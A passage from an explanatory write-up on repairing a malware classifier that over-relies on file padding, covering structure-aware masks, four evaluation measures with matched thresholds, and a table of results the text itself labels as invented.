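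The cutout study proposes masks that follow the structure of the file, for instance by staying within one section or by hiding a range of bytes before converting the file to an image. For padding, this would mean replacing the filler in some copies of both harmless and malicious files, which is close to random padding. A heatmap can help find the region, but the section table shows more accurately where the mask should begin and end.

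### Measuring the repaired classifier

Four measurements show whether retraining worked: the false-positive rate on padded harmless files, the detection rate on padded malware, accuracy on all held-out files, and the change in score when only the padding changes. The old and new classifiers need comparable thresholds, because otherwise a general drop in scores could be mistaken for a correction of the padding error. One way to make them comparable is to set each threshold so that the classifier flags 1 per cent of a separate set of unpadded harmless files.

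The following invented results come from a test on 5,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious files, with 1,000 of each padded. All four classifiers flag 1 per cent of the unpadded harmless files and 94 per cent of the unpadded malware.

| Measurement | Original | Penalty that only changes the heatmap | Too many padded harmless files | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded harmless files flagged | 6% | 6% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
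| Padded malware caught | 95% | 95% | 71% | 91% |
| Accuracy on all files | 96.1% | 96.1% | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| Change in log-odds from added filler | +2.3 | +2.3 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Padding's share of the heatmap | 35% | 3% | 25% | 3% |

The useless penalty and the successful repair produce the same heatmap share, so a darker heatmap doesn't show that retraining worked. The original and repaired classifiers have nearly the same overall accuracy, because the repair removes 48 false positives but adds 40 misses. The classifier trained on too many padded harmless files has the fewest false positives, but malware authors could evade it just by adding padding.

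The successful repair causes 40 misses, and whether that is acceptable depends on where the classifier runs. If padded harmless files outnumber padded malware by 100 to 1, the repair also prevents 4,800 false alarms. A separate check for large unexplained overlays may catch some of the missed files without making the classifier rely on padding as much as it did before.
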